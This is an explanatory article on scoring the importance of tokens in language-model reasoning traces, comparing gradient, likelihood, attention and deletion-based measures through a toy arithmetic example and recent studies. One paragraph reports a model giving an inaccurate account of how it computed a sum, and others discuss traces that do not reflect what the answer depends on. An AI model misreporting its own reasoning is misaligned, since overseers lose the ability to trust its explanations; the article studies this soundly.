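# Gradient, likelihood and attention scores for reasoning tokens, and when each tracks what the answer depends on

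## Reasoning traces and the scores given to their tokens

A reasoning trace, also commonly called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. Some models write a trace because the user tells them to think step by step, others because their developers trained them to. On hard problems, a model usually answers more accurately with a trace than without one. Traces can be long. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 traces that DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B wrote for ten difficult mathematics problems, which averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens per trace.

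The 4,208 tokens are unlikely to matter equally to the answer. Researchers have proposed several scores for each token's importance that take little compute to calculate. How far to trust these scores depends on what "importance" means, because the word covers at least two quantities that can differ widely for the same token.

### How a model writes a trace

A token is the unit in which a model handles text, which can be a word, a piece of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The model's input therefore includes its own earlier tokens as well as the question. Because the draw is random, the same question yields different traces on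 different runs. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore treat a reasoning model as a distribution over possible traces, and any one trace as a single sample from it.

In the example used throughout, a model must work out how many eggs are in 7 crates of 12. Its trace is "So we multiply. 7 × 12 = 84." and its answer is 84. The model gave "So" a probability of 0.05 when it began the trace, and "84" a probability of 0.98 when it reached the product. These probabilities are invented, and "84" is treated as one token for simplicity.

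Researchers mostly work with the logarithms of such probabilities, because the probability of a run of tokens is a product and logarithms turn products into sums. Natural logarithms give values in nats. A token that was certain has a log-probability of zero, and less likely tokens have more negative ones. Dropping the minus sign gives the token's self-information, or surprisal, which is 3.00 nats for "So" and 0.02 nats for "84".

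Each token position has a hidden state, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that stands for that token, and each layer in turn adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the hidden state the residual stream because it builds up this way. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

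Information moves between positions only through components called attention heads. For each token, a head computes attention weights over that token and all earlier ones, which are never negative and sum to one. The head then computes a "value" vector from each of these tokens' hidden states, averages the vectors using the weights, and adds a transformed version of the result to the current token's hidden state. For example, when the model is about to answer the egg question, some head may put most of its weight on the "84" in the trace and so carry the number forward. Elhage and colleagues emphasise that the weights determine where the information comes from but not what information the head moves. A large weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero adds almost nothing to the current token's hidden state.

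### The answer log-likelihood

To measure importance one needs an outcome to watch. The usual choice is the answer log-likelihood, log p(a | x, c), where x is the question, c the trace and a some stated answer. To get it, a researcher gives the model the question, the trace and the answer as one finished text. The model generates nothing. A single pass over the text produces, at every position, the probability the model would have given to the token that in fact comes next, and the researcher adds up the logarithms over the tokens of the answer:

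log p(a | x, c) = Σⱼ log p(aⱼ | x, c, a₁ … aⱼ₋₁)

In the egg example the sum has one term. The answer log-likelihood is for the 84 that the model gives as its answer after the whole trace. The earlier "84", with probability 0.98, is part of the trace, and the model predicted it from "7 × 12 =".

One can edit the trace, run the pass again and measure the change in the answer's log-probability. A fall of 0.69 nats means that the edit halved the probability of the answer. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) instead measures the log-probability of the correct answer after each step of the trace and credits that step with the change.

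Which answer to use for a depends on the purpose of the score. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, use the correct answer, which makes sense if the aim is to preserve accuracy. To explain how a model reached a wrong answer, a researcher would use that wrong answer instead. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, distinguish the correct answer from the model's answer in their measurements, and by default they track the answer the model originally gave. Longer answers have more terms in the sum, so some researchers divide by the number of answer tokens. When the answer stays the same, this only rescales the comparison.

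### Three families of score and what people want them for

Gradient scores start from the derivative of the answer's log-likelihood with respect to a token's internal representation, which measures how much a small change in that representation would change the log-likelihood. Likelihood scores rate a token by its self-information, which is higher when the model assigned the token a lower probability just before writing it. Attention scores add up the attention weights a token receives from later positions, often only those in the answer.

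Self-information is the only one of these scores that does not use the answer. "So" scores 3.00 nats and "84" scores 0.02 no matter what one asks about the trace.

All three scores are attractive because they take little compute. They need one forward pass over the finished trace, plus one backward pass for the gradient. Removing each token in turn takes a further pass per token, which is over 4,000 passes for the average trace in *Thought Anchors*. Letting the model rewrite the trace takes even more compute. Bogdan and colleagues sampled 100 continuations per sentence, or roughly 14,000 for a trace of 144 sentences.

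These scores are most often used to shorten traces. Long traces take time and memory, so Zhao and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring share of each trace's tokens (the retention budget) and train the model on what is left so that it learns to write shorter traces. Scores are also used to choose what a model should learn from. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) ranks the segments of a trace for this purpose with integrated gradients, a score that accumulates gradients along a path from an uninformative input to the real one.

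Other researchers want to check which reasoning an answer depends on. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), for example, separates "true-thinking" steps, which the model follows to its prediction, from "decorative" steps, which have minimal causal effect on it. This use is more demanding than shortening, where a pruning score is good enough if the retrained model still answers correctly, whatever the reason the score worked. To show whether a stated reason drove a particular decision, the score has to be right about that decision.

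Reading the trace cannot settle which sentences the answer depends on. Du and colleagues describe two self-checking sentences in one model's solution to a geometry problem. Both begin with "Alternatively" and raise the possibility of an error. One had no effect on the probability that the model would reach its final answer, while the other raised that probability from about 52% to about 94%.

### Two meanings of "depends on"

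To test whether the answer 84 depends on the word "multiply", we can delete the word and leave the rest of the trace unchanged, so that it reads "So we. 7 × 12 = 84." The model will almost certainly still answer 84, because the trace contains the product. The fall in the answer's log-likelihood from an edit like this, with the later text kept, is the **fixed-trace effect**.

Now suppose we replace "multiply" with "add" and have the model regenerate everything after that word. It may well continue with "7 + 12 = 19" and answer 19, or it may correct the mistake and leave the answer unchanged. The resulting change in the answer is the **resampling effect**. For "multiply", the fixed-trace effect is close to zero, but the resampling effect may be large.

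The "84" in the trace can show the opposite pattern. If we delete it and keep the rest, the model has to do the multiplication when it answers. That is easy for 7 × 12, but for a product of two four-digit numbers the answer log-likelihood could drop a lot. If we instead resample from "7 × 12 =", the model writes "84" again 98 times in 100, so little changes. To learn what a different number would have done, we have to require that the replacement be different, and some resampling experiments do compare only against replacements that differ in meaning.

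A line of probability makes the relation between the two effects plain. Let c≤ᵢ be the trace up to and including token i, and let r be some way of writing the rest. The probability that the model ends up at answer a, before the rest exists, is an average over all the ways the rest could go:

p(a | x, c≤ᵢ) = Σᵣ p(r | x, c≤ᵢ) · p(a | x, c≤ᵢ, r)

A fixed-trace effect is the change in the last factor when r is held at the text the model wrote. A resampling effect includes changes in both factors. "Multiply" affects the answer through p(r | x, c≤ᵢ), by making "7 × 12 = 84" the likely continuation. Once that continuation is written, "Multiply" has no further effect on the answer.

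Something similar happens in real traces. When Bogdan and colleagues forced the model to answer straight after each sentence, calculations shifted the answers most. Sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt had larger effects when the model instead wrote the rest of the trace again. The parallel with the egg example is loose, because forcing an early answer discards the later text rather than holding it fixed, but the ranking of sentences did depend on how their effect was measured.

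A small fixed-trace effect is weak evidence that a token's content is unused, because the trace may repeat that content elsewhere. If a longer version of the egg trace ends with "That makes 84 eggs," the number appears twice. Deleting either copy leaves the other to supply it, so each has a fixed-trace effect near zero, even if deleting both would hurt. Long traces contain many such repeats. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that altering or deleting a single step made no meaningful difference in the vast majority of cases, and attributes this to redundancy.

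A score may track one of the two effects and miss the other. Gradient and attention scores come from a pass over the finished text, so they carry information about that continuation only, not about those a different token would have led to. Self-information reflects the model's options when it wrote the token, and a high value means the trace could easily have gone another way. It doesn't show whether the answer would then have been different. "So" has a self-information of 3.00 nats because the model would usually have opened with some other word, but most of those openings would presumably have led to 84 as well.

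In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction between causes within a given trace, which they call local, and causes that act on the distribution of traces. They chose to study local causes partly because this avoids the computation needed for resampling. They also name a further level, the mechanisms inside the model, but set it aside.

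Neither effect establishes what happens at that level. The model might have got 84 from the question alone, in which case the trace is a plausible derivation that the answer didn't depend on. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a shortcut from prompt to answer that bypasses the trace. Experiments that remove the trace can help expose such a shortcut, but when the answer does depend on the trace, they can't show that the text is an accurate report. In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026) rank tokens by deleting them one after another. They explicitly present the ranks as measures of how sensitive the likelihood is to deletion, not as explanations of the model's internal computation.

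The gap matters because many people read traces as explanations. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. It classified 217 of them as resting a central claim on the trace as an account of the model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues argue that a trace can be trusted in this way only if its steps affect the conclusion, the conclusion depends on them, and the trace discloses the critical causes of the answer. Its reasoning should also be sound. They cite an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. When asked how it got the sum, the model described carrying digits in the way children learn at school. The analysis of its internals instead found a mixture of addition and a kind of lookup table for numbers near 36 and near 60. The model's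 description left out the lookup table.

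## Removing tokens to measure what the answer depends on

The simplest way to test whether an answer depends on a token is to remove the token and measure the answer's probability again. Gradient and attention scores are attractive largely as a way to predict the result of this experiment with less compute, so the experiment is the natural standard for judging them. However, researchers run it in several ways, and the results can differ.

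### The leave-one-out effect

Let c∖i stand for the trace c with token i removed and every other token kept. The leave-one-out effect of token i is the resulting fall in the answer log-likelihood:

LOOᵢ = log p(a | x, c) − log p(a | x, c∖i)

This formula expresses the fixed-trace effect, and it works equally well for a sentence or a step. The value is positive if the token made the answer more likely and negative if it made the answer less likely, as an arithmetic slip that the model later corrected might do.

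A toy model of the egg problem puts numbers to this. Suppose that the log-odds of the answer 84 (the logarithm of its probability divided by the combined probability of all other answers) are

z = −2 + 6m

where m is 1 if the trace contains "84" and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of the answer is then sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the answer log-likelihood is log sigmoid(z). With "84" in the trace, z is 4, the answer has a probability of 0.98 and its log-likelihood is −0.02. Without it, z is −2, the probability falls to 0.12 and the log-likelihood to −2.13. The leave-one-out effect of "84" is therefore 2.11 nats. "So" does not enter the formula, so removing it costs nothing. Self-information ranks the two tokens the other way round, with 3.00 nats for "So" and 0.02 for "84".

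For the longer egg trace, which ends with "That makes 84 eggs," suppose that either copy of the number is enough:

z = −2 + 6[1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)]

The square bracket equals 1 if at least one copy is present and 0 if both are gone.

| Copies of "84" in the trace | Removed | z | Answer probability | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | "So" | 4 | 0.98 | 0 |
| One | "84" | −2 | 0.12 | 2.11 |
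| Two | Either copy | 4 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Two | Both copies | −2 | 0.12 | 2.11 |

The correct result for removing either copy alone is zero, so more precise measurement would not reveal that the answer depends on the number. Removing tokens in pairs would reveal it, but a trace of 4,208 tokens has almost 8.9 million pairs, and this method would also miss the dependence if the trace contained a third copy.

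Tokens that work only in combination produce the opposite error. If the tokenizer splits 84 into "8" and "4" and the answer needs both digits, removing either one lowers the answer's log-probability by 2.11 nats. The two effects add up to 4.22 nats, twice the effect of removing the whole number, so leave-one-out effects are not shares of a fixed total.

### What stays behind after a removal

The simplest way to remove a token is to delete it from the text and run the model on what is left. The model then recomputes every later hidden state without the token, but the later words remain in the text. If we delete "12" from "7 × 12 = 84", the model can still copy the product. Deletion also moves all later tokens one position earlier, and the tokenizer may divide the text differently around the cut. When Wei and colleagues re-implemented an earlier sentence-deletion method, newline characters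 merged with their neighbours, and the code often failed to match the tokens of the original trace to those of the shortened one.

Replacing a token with a placeholder keeps the text's length and the other tokens' positions the same, but the model also responds to the placeholder. A blank after "7 × 12 =" may prompt the model to work out the product, while a wrong number tests whether the model can be misled, not whether it needs the right number.

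Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid having to choose a placeholder by averaging over all of them. They developed the method for tokens in a prompt, but it carries over to a trace. The score compares the probability of the response given the real token with an average over every token in the vocabulary. Each replacement v counts in proportion to how probable the model makes it given the text on both sides:

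Aᵢ = log p(response | text) − log Σᵥ p(v | rest of text) · p(response | text with v at position i)

In the short egg trace, the model gave "84" a probability of 0.98, and only a full stop follows it, so the original token makes up almost all of the average. If every other replacement is as bad for the answer as having no number at all, the score is 0.02 nats, against 2.11 for deletion. The small score correctly measures how much the token's identity adds when the surrounding text already makes it predictable. A predictable token can hardly score high on this measure, however much the answer relies on it.

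Another option is to leave the text alone and block attention to the token. Bogdan and colleagues did this for whole sentences in *Thought Anchors*. Because information moves between positions only through attention, blocking every head in every layer at all later positions cuts the token off completely. The later words stay the same, as they do with deletion, but they also keep their positions. Blocking only the attention from the answer is much weaker, because later tokens in the trace have already attended to the blocked token and their hidden states may carry its content to the answer. Singh and Hakkani-Tür make the same point about cache eviction, which saves memory by discarding the stored vectors of some tokens during generation. A discarded token may still influence the output through the stored vectors of other tokens, whereas a token deleted from the text before the pass cannot.

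One can also set the token's hidden state to zero at some layer. Information from the token may already have reached other positions through attention at earlier layers, so how much this removes depends on the layer. The position remains, and attention heads can still put weight on it, which leaves less for other tokens. An all-zero vector is also unlike the hidden states the model normally produces, which may account for part of any change in the answer. Gradient times activation approximates the effect of zeroing, so a mismatch between that score and the effect of deleting the token from the text may come from the approximation or from the difference between the two edits.

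Deletion can also leave broken text of a kind that is rare in the model's training data, such as "So we. 7 × 12 = 84." Some of the fall in the answer log-likelihood may therefore come from the broken language rather than the missing content. This problem is probably worse when deleting single tokens than whole steps, and probably grows as deletions cover more of the trace. Deleting the same number of tokens at random is a useful control. It also damages the language, so it gives a baseline for judging the chosen deletions.

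*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* deals with broken text by limiting how improbable the shortened trace may become. Its measure, attainability, uses perplexity, which is the exponential of the average self-information per token. The full trace scores 1, and the correct answer placed straight after the question scores 0. The researchers required a score of at least 0.8. When they raised the requirement to 0.99, more steps had to stay, including some they judged inessential to the answer. A strict limit thus makes some steps look important only because the text becomes too improbable without them.

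### Greedy pruning

With two copies of "84", the first deletion costs nothing and the second costs 2.11 nats. A procedure that deletes tokens one after another and measures again each time will therefore notice the second copy once the first has gone. Singh and Hakkani-Tür built such a procedure in January 2026 and called it greedy pruning, because at each step it takes the cheapest deletion without looking further ahead:

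1. Start with all n tokens of the trace.
2. For each token that remains, delete that token alone and compute an objective, such as the answer log-likelihood, on the shortened text.
3. Permanently remove the token whose deletion leaves the objective highest, and record its place in the order.
4. Go back to step 2 until only the desired share of the tokens is left.

Tokens removed later rank as more important. The procedure is not guaranteed to find the best subset of a given size, because a deletion that has little effect now may rule out a better combination later.

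The method also takes a lot of computation. Cutting a trace from n tokens to m takes n + (n − 1) + … + (m + 1) evaluations, or [n(n + 1) − m(m + 1)] / 2. The traces that Singh and Hakkani-Tür checked by hand came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and averaged about 300 tokens. Halving a 300-token trace takes about 34,000 evaluations, and halving a 4,208-token trace takes about 6.6 million. They used ordinary models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and did not apply the method to DeepSeek-style reasoning models because of the computation involved. Their suggestions for reducing the computation include deleting several tokens per round and predicting the effects from attention weights.

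What the ranks mean depends on the objective in step 2. The answer-only objective is the answer log-likelihood on the kept tokens, log p(a | x, kept tokens). The joint objective, which Singh and Hakkani-Tür used by default, is log p(kept tokens, a | x). It adds the log-probabilities of the kept tokens to that of the answer. Deleting a token therefore removes the token's own log-probability from the sum, and because log-probabilities are negative or zero, this pushes the objective up. With sᵢ for the self-information of token i in the current trace, the full change is

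change in joint objective = sᵢ − (rise in self-information of the later kept tokens) − LOOᵢ

In the egg trace, deleting "So" changes the objective by +3.00 nats, less whatever the later tokens lose. Deleting "84" changes it by about 0.02 − 2.11 = −2.09, so greedy pruning would keep the number. Suppose instead that the model had given "84" a probability of only 0.05. If later tokens were unaffected, deleting "84" would raise the objective by 3.00 − 2.11 = 0.89 nats, though the probability of the answer would drop from 0.98 to 0.12. Greedy pruning would then remove "84" before a perfectly predictable filler word that nothing depends on, because deleting the filler would leave the objective unchanged.

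The joint objective thus favors deleting surprising tokens, so it doesn't measure answer dependence alone. It also favors keeping tokens that make the later text predictable. Deleting "7 × 12" would make the "84" in the trace more surprising, which counts against the deletion even if the answer no longer needs those tokens. A token can therefore rank high because it helps predict later text in the trace, even if it has no effect on the answer.

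Singh and Hakkani-Tür's comparison suggests that the difference matters in practice. They had a language model sort the tokens of 1,000 GSM8K traces into six categories. Under the joint objective, greedy pruning kept mathematical symbols far longer than average and removed pronouns and other references early. Under the answer-only objective, it still kept symbols longer than references, but the gaps shrank, and several other categories came close to the rate expected from random deletion. Much of the pattern under the joint objective therefore came from the likelihood of the kept text. One likely reason is that mathematical symbols are often predictable, as "84" was after "7 × 12 =", so the joint objective gains little from deleting them. Another is that most single deletions may barely affect the answer, so that tiny differences decide the answer-only order.

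The answer-only traces were worse for training a second model, which supports using the joint objective to shorten traces but not treating the joint ranks as a measure of what the answer depends on. The ranks also vary with the model that computes them. When Singh and Hakkani-Tür computed them with the weaker Llama-2-7B instead of Qwen2.5-7B, symbols still survived longest, but the names of people and objects went from below-average to above-average survival.

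To test whether tokens' importance ranks change as a trace shrinks, one experiment compared two forecasts of which tokens greedy pruning would remove next. A "frozen" forecast used the deletion effects measured on the full trace. The other used effects measured after pruning had removed the previous tenth of the trace. The more recent measurements predicted the removals better throughout, especially at intermediate lengths, which indicates that a token's importance changes as other tokens are removed.

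Redundancy would produce this pattern, since the last copy of a number becomes important only when the others are gone. But deleting tokens also makes the text more fragmentary, and under the joint objective, which Singh and Hakkani-Tür used for this test, each deletion changes the self-information of the remaining tokens. So although the result shows that one round of leave-one-out effects can't stand in for the whole pruning order, we can't tell from it how much of the shift comes from repeated content.

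### From the answer to every later step

"Multiply" has almost no leave-one-out effect on the answer 84, but it may have a large effect on the likelihood of the next step, "7 × 12 = 84". AttriCoT (Wei et al., June 2026) measures both kinds of effect. It divides the question and the output into units, usually paragraphs, and estimates how much each unit contributed to the log-probability of every later unit.

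The model behind it is a set of linear structural equations, one for each output unit t:

log p(unit t | earlier units) ≈ γₜ + Σₛ βₛₜ · [1 if unit s is present, 0 if it isn't]

The coefficient βₛₜ is the importance of unit s for unit t. Wei and colleagues average the log-probability over the tokens in unit t so that long units don't dominate. They remove units, run the model on each shortened text, and fit the coefficients by least squares.

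A single pass over a shortened text gives the probabilities of all the remaining tokens, so it measures the effect of the removal on every later unit. The number of passes therefore grows in proportion to the number of units, while the number of effects measured grows with its square. For 100 output units, 100 removals and one pass over the original text give all 4,950 effects of one output unit on a later one. Each unit in the question takes one more pass.

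In its default form, AttriCoT removes each unit once and uses no penalty on the size of the coefficients. The least-squares fit is then exact. The intact text fixes the sum of γₜ and all the coefficients, and the text without unit s fixes the same sum without βₛₜ. Subtracting one from the other leaves

βₛₜ = log p(unit t | all earlier units) − log p(unit t | all earlier units except s)

which is simply the leave-one-out effect of unit s on unit t. The structural equations provide a causal reading of these numbers but don't change them, and two copies of a result still hide each other.

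A second version of AttriCoT also removes random pairs of units, as many pairs as there are units, which can reveal redundancy. If we fit the linear equation to the four possible versions of the two-copy egg trace (both copies, either one, neither), each copy gets a coefficient of 1.05 nats, half the drop from removing both. But the redundant pair has to be among those drawn, and with 100 units, 100 draws cover about 2% of the 4,950 possible pairs. This may be why the extra removals made little difference in Wei and colleagues' tests.

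Those tests covered four reasoning models and five datasets in mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. Wei and colleagues used each method to rank the units before a given output unit. They then removed up to 20% of those units, starting with the top-ranked, and plotted the fall in the output unit's log-probability. A good ranking makes the curve rise quickly, so a larger area under this perturbation curve is better. On GSM8K with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek, the area was 231 for AttriCoT and 232 for the version with pairs. It was 196 for the sentence masking of *Thought Anchors*, adapted to the same units, and 136 for GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger language model that read the text and ranked the units with the help of a worked example.

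Wei and colleagues report that AttriCoT improves on sentence masking by "up to 15-30%" on GSM8K, but their table of areas shows a wider range. AttriCoT gained between 3% and 19% over the better of two versions of masking, depending on the model, and between 19% and 69% over the other version, which first takes a logarithm of the measured differences. AttriCoT also beat the better version on the other four datasets, except on the logic puzzles with Qwen3-8B, where masking led by less than 1%.

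The perturbation curve favours AttriCoT to some extent because both measure the fall in the log-probability of the text the model wrote. Sentence masking also removes one unit at a time, but it measures how much the model's whole distribution over next tokens changes. A sentence that changes the probabilities of many alternatives without making the written text less likely would therefore rank high under masking but add nothing to the curve's area. AttriCoT has a real advantage for explaining the text as written, but that doesn't make it better at finding the sentences that steer the model between alternatives.

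Wei and colleagues also tried a method that needs less compute, which blocks attention in one layer. They set the attention weights on a unit to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, and sent the result to the model's output through a short network that skipped any later layers. They ignored the changes that a real removal would cause in the hidden states of the units in between. The area for the Llama model fell to 107, less than half of AttriCoT's. The test shows that this kind of shortcut is a poor substitute for deletion, but it doesn't separate the harm done by skipping layers from the harm done by ignoring the changes in hidden states.

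### How much of a trace can go

If deleting a single step rarely changes the answer because other steps carry the same content, a researcher can look for a small set of steps that is enough to produce the answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* searches for such a set, which it calls the core. The experiments used five reasoning models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters and two sets of mathematics problems, HARP and MATH-500. A shortened trace counted as sufficient if the model, made to answer immediately after it, was correct in at least four of five attempts, and if the trace also met the attainability limit of 0.8.

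Before removing any other steps, the researchers kept only problems that the model solved with a trace and got wrong at least four times in five without one. They then deleted every step that stated the answer or was enough on its own to produce it, and dropped the traces that no longer led to the correct answer. On HARP, only about a third of the remaining traces from the three DeepSeek-distilled models passed this last filter. In the rest, the answer depended on at least one of the deleted steps, so the results on removable steps don't apply to them.

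The researchers took the shortest sufficient opening stretch of each surviving trace, which averaged between 34% and 64% of the steps, depending on the model and dataset. They then tried to remove further steps in three orders. The first was based on gradients and began with the steps that had the least influence on later ones. For the second, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the trace, picked out the steps that contributed to the answer and ranked them. The third was random.

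| Order of removal | Average share of the opening stretch left in the core |
|---|---|
| Gradient influence | 18% to 31% |
| Random | 22% to 33% |
| Ranking by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% to 43% |

In all three cases, most of the steps could be removed. The gradient order gave the smallest core in nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, and random order gave the smallest on HARP with OLMo-3-7B-Think. The gradient order's lead over random order was only about 2 to 4 percentage points. Whichever order was used, most of the reduction came from repeatedly testing whether the remaining steps were sufficient. The ranking that Gemini produced by reading the text did worse than random order in every combination.

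The success of random order also suggests that a trace often has several possible cores. In the two-copy egg trace, we delete whichever copy we try to remove first, and the other then counts as important, although the two are interchangeable. If a step is in a core, it is necessary once the steps outside that core have been removed. This is a weaker claim than saying that the answer depended on that step in the full trace.

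The researchers next tested whether the model's activations, its hidden states at each layer, distinguish important steps from removable ones. They trained a probe, a small classifier, on each step's activations, averaged over its tokens. Steps in the core counted as important, and steps they had ruled out at the start using gradients counted as removable. They left out the steps in between, roughly 40% to 53% of each opening stretch. On balanced sets where guessing would score 50%, the probes were right about 80% to 84% of the time. Gemini, judging from the text, scored no more than about 60%, even when given the whole trace. Probes given activations from steps processed without the preceding text scored between 57% and 76%.

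The gradients helped to choose the labels, so the probes might have learned only to recognise steps with large gradients. To check, the researchers trained new probes on labels from the random-order removals, and these were still right 75% to 83% of the time. A step's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so the probes predicted whether the step was removable without using the later steps that might use it.

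This is good evidence that the activations contain information about which steps will matter. It is weaker evidence that models "know" this, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. Probes trained on one model's activations also predicted the labels of steps written by a different model, about as well as probes trained on the activations of the model that wrote them. The information may therefore be something any capable model picks up from the problem and the trace so far, such as whether a step produces a new result. Excluding the middle group also makes the task easier, so accuracy on an unfiltered trace would probably be lower.

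## Scores from the gradient of the answer's log-likelihood

The gradient of the answer's log-likelihood estimates the effect of removing each token without removing any. The estimate is good if the log-likelihood falls almost linearly as a token is gradually removed, but it can be badly wrong if the change is nonlinear.

### From removal to a derivative

Let hᵢ be the hidden state of token i at some layer, and let L(hᵢ) be the answer log-likelihood as a function of that one vector, with the text fixed. Setting the hidden state to zero lowers the answer log-likelihood by L(hᵢ) − L(0), but measuring this takes a new pass. A first-order Taylor expansion instead approximates L near its current value by a straight line:

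L(hᵢ + δ) ≈ L(hᵢ) + gᵢ · δ, where gᵢ = ∂L/∂hᵢ

The gradient gᵢ has one entry for each coordinate of hᵢ, which is the rate at which L rises as that coordinate increases. Setting the hidden state to zero means adding δ = −hᵢ, so the estimated fall is

L(hᵢ) − L(0) ≈ gᵢ · hᵢ

This inner product is called **gradient times activation**. Like the leave-one-out effect, it is positive for a token that supports the answer and negative for one that counts against it. The inner product of gᵢ with hᵢ − h′ estimates the effect of replacing hᵢ with a placeholder vector h′.

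The **gradient norm** keeps only the size of gᵢ. The L2 norm, the vector's ordinary length, is the largest first-order change in L from moving hᵢ a distance of one unit. The L1 norm, the sum of the entries' absolute values, is the largest first-order change when each coordinate can move by up to one unit. Both norms measure sensitivity in the direction that changes L most, whereas removing the token moves its hidden state towards zero.

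The gradient norm can't separate a token that supports the answer from one that hurts it, or from one whose removal would make no difference. Suppose that three tokens have hidden states with two coordinates, and that the gradient for each is (3, 4), whose L2 norm is 5. If a token's hidden state is (0.3, 0.4), gradient times activation is 2.5, and zeroing the state should lower the answer log-likelihood by about that much. If the state is (−0.3, −0.4), the product is −2.5, and zeroing the state should raise it. If the state is (0.4, −0.3), the product is 0, which predicts no change.

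The backward pass starts from the answer's log-likelihood and applies the chain rule layer by layer down to the embeddings. Because it reuses each intermediate result, it computes gᵢ for every token at every layer in one pass, typically with about twice the compute of a forward pass.

The gradient includes a token's influence through the hidden states of later tokens, because those positions attend to it. It leaves out any influence on which later tokens the model wrote, so gradient scores estimate fixed-trace effects.

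As with zeroing itself, the result depends on the layer. After the last layer, no attention is left to carry information between positions, so the gradient there is exactly zero for every trace token except possibly the last, where the model may predict the start of the answer.

### Saturation

In the toy model of the egg problem, the log-odds of the answer 84 are z = −2 + 6m, where m is 1 if the trace contains "84". If we let m vary continuously, it can play the part of the hidden state. The derivative of the answer log-likelihood is

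dL/dm = 6(1 − p)

where p is the probability of the answer. With "84" in the trace, p is 0.98 and the derivative is 0.11. Since m is 1, gradient times activation is also 0.11, but removing the number costs 2.11 nats. The estimate is almost 20 times too small.

The log-likelihood cannot rise above zero, and it flattens out as the answer becomes certain. Near m = 1, weakening "84" slightly therefore has little effect, although removing it completely would have a large one. This problem is called **saturation**, and differentiating the log-odds z, also known as the margin, avoids this form of it. The derivative of z is 6, which equals the drop in z when "84" is removed, but the two match exactly only because z is linear in the toy model. In a real model the margin is also nonlinear, but it doesn't flatten just because the answer is nearly certain.

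For a real hidden state, the two gradients have a simple relation:

∂L/∂hᵢ = (1 − p) · ∂z/∂hᵢ

The factor 1 − p is the same for every token in a trace, so it doesn't change their order, but it distorts comparisons between traces. If the answer in another trace has a probability of 0.50, the factor there is 28 times that of the egg trace. A token in that trace whose removal shifts the log-odds by only 1 gets a score of 0.50, while "84" gets 0.11 even though its removal shifts them by 6. Pooling the tokens of many traces and pruning those with the smallest gradients will therefore remove the largest share from the traces with the most confident answers.

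Answers with several tokens also complicate the ranking within a trace. Each answer token has its own margin and its own factor, and the gradient of L is the sum of the answer tokens' contributions. If the model gives high probability to the first digit of its answer but is less certain about the second, trace tokens that determine the second digit score higher, even if removing those that determine the first would damage the answer just as much.

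A different kind of saturation occurs when the trace contains "84" twice and either copy is enough. The margin is now z = −2 + 6[1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)], and its derivative with respect to m₁ is 6(1 − m₂), which is zero while the other copy is present. Both copies therefore get a gradient of zero, even when the margin is used instead of the log-likelihood. The gradient correctly estimates the leave-one-out effect here, so it also misses the dependence that only removing both copies would reveal.

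### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deals with saturation by taking gradients at many points between an uninformative baseline and the real input. For the egg trace, we can use a baseline m′ in which every m is zero and raise all of them together to their real values. The score is the average gradient along this path times the distance travelled:

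IGᵢ = (mᵢ − m′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂L/∂mᵢ dα, with the derivative taken at m′ + α(m − m′)

With one copy of "84", the gradient is 5.28 at the start of the path, 1.61 halfway and 0.11 at the end. Its average over the path is 2.11, which equals the drop in the answer's log-likelihood when the number is removed. With two copies, each has a positive gradient early on, when the other is still only weakly present, and each gets a score of 1.05.

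The scores always add up to L(m) − L(m′), the difference in answer log-likelihood between the real input and the baseline. This property, called completeness, follows from the chain rule. At each point on the path, the rate at which L changes is the sum, over all tokens, of each token's gradient times the rate at which that token changes. Integrating this rate over the path gives the total change in L.

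Because of completeness, the scores add up to a fixed total, unlike leave-one-out effects. But we can't tell from a token's share of that total what would happen if we removed the token. For example, if the tokenizer splits 84 into "8" and "4" and the answer needs both, removing either one takes away something the answer needs, even though each has only a share of the total.

| Trace | Gradient times activation | Leave-one-out effect | Integrated gradients |
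|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of "84" | 0.11 | 2.11 | 2.11 |
| Two copies, either is enough (each copy) | 0 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Digits "8" and "4", both needed (each digit) | 0.11 | 2.11 | 1.05 |

Integrated gradients gives all four tokens a score of 1.05, even though removing just one copy would not hurt the answer and removing either digit would. The scores show that the answer relies on the copies, but not that the copies are redundant.

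The split also depends on the path. If we raise copy one from 0 to 1 and then copy two, copy one gets the full 2.11 and copy two gets nothing. The straight path treats the copies equally, which seems fair, but nothing in the model's behaviour makes it the correct path. If we moved only one copy from 0 to 1 while the other stayed at 1, the moving copy's score would be zero, the same as its leave-one-out effect.

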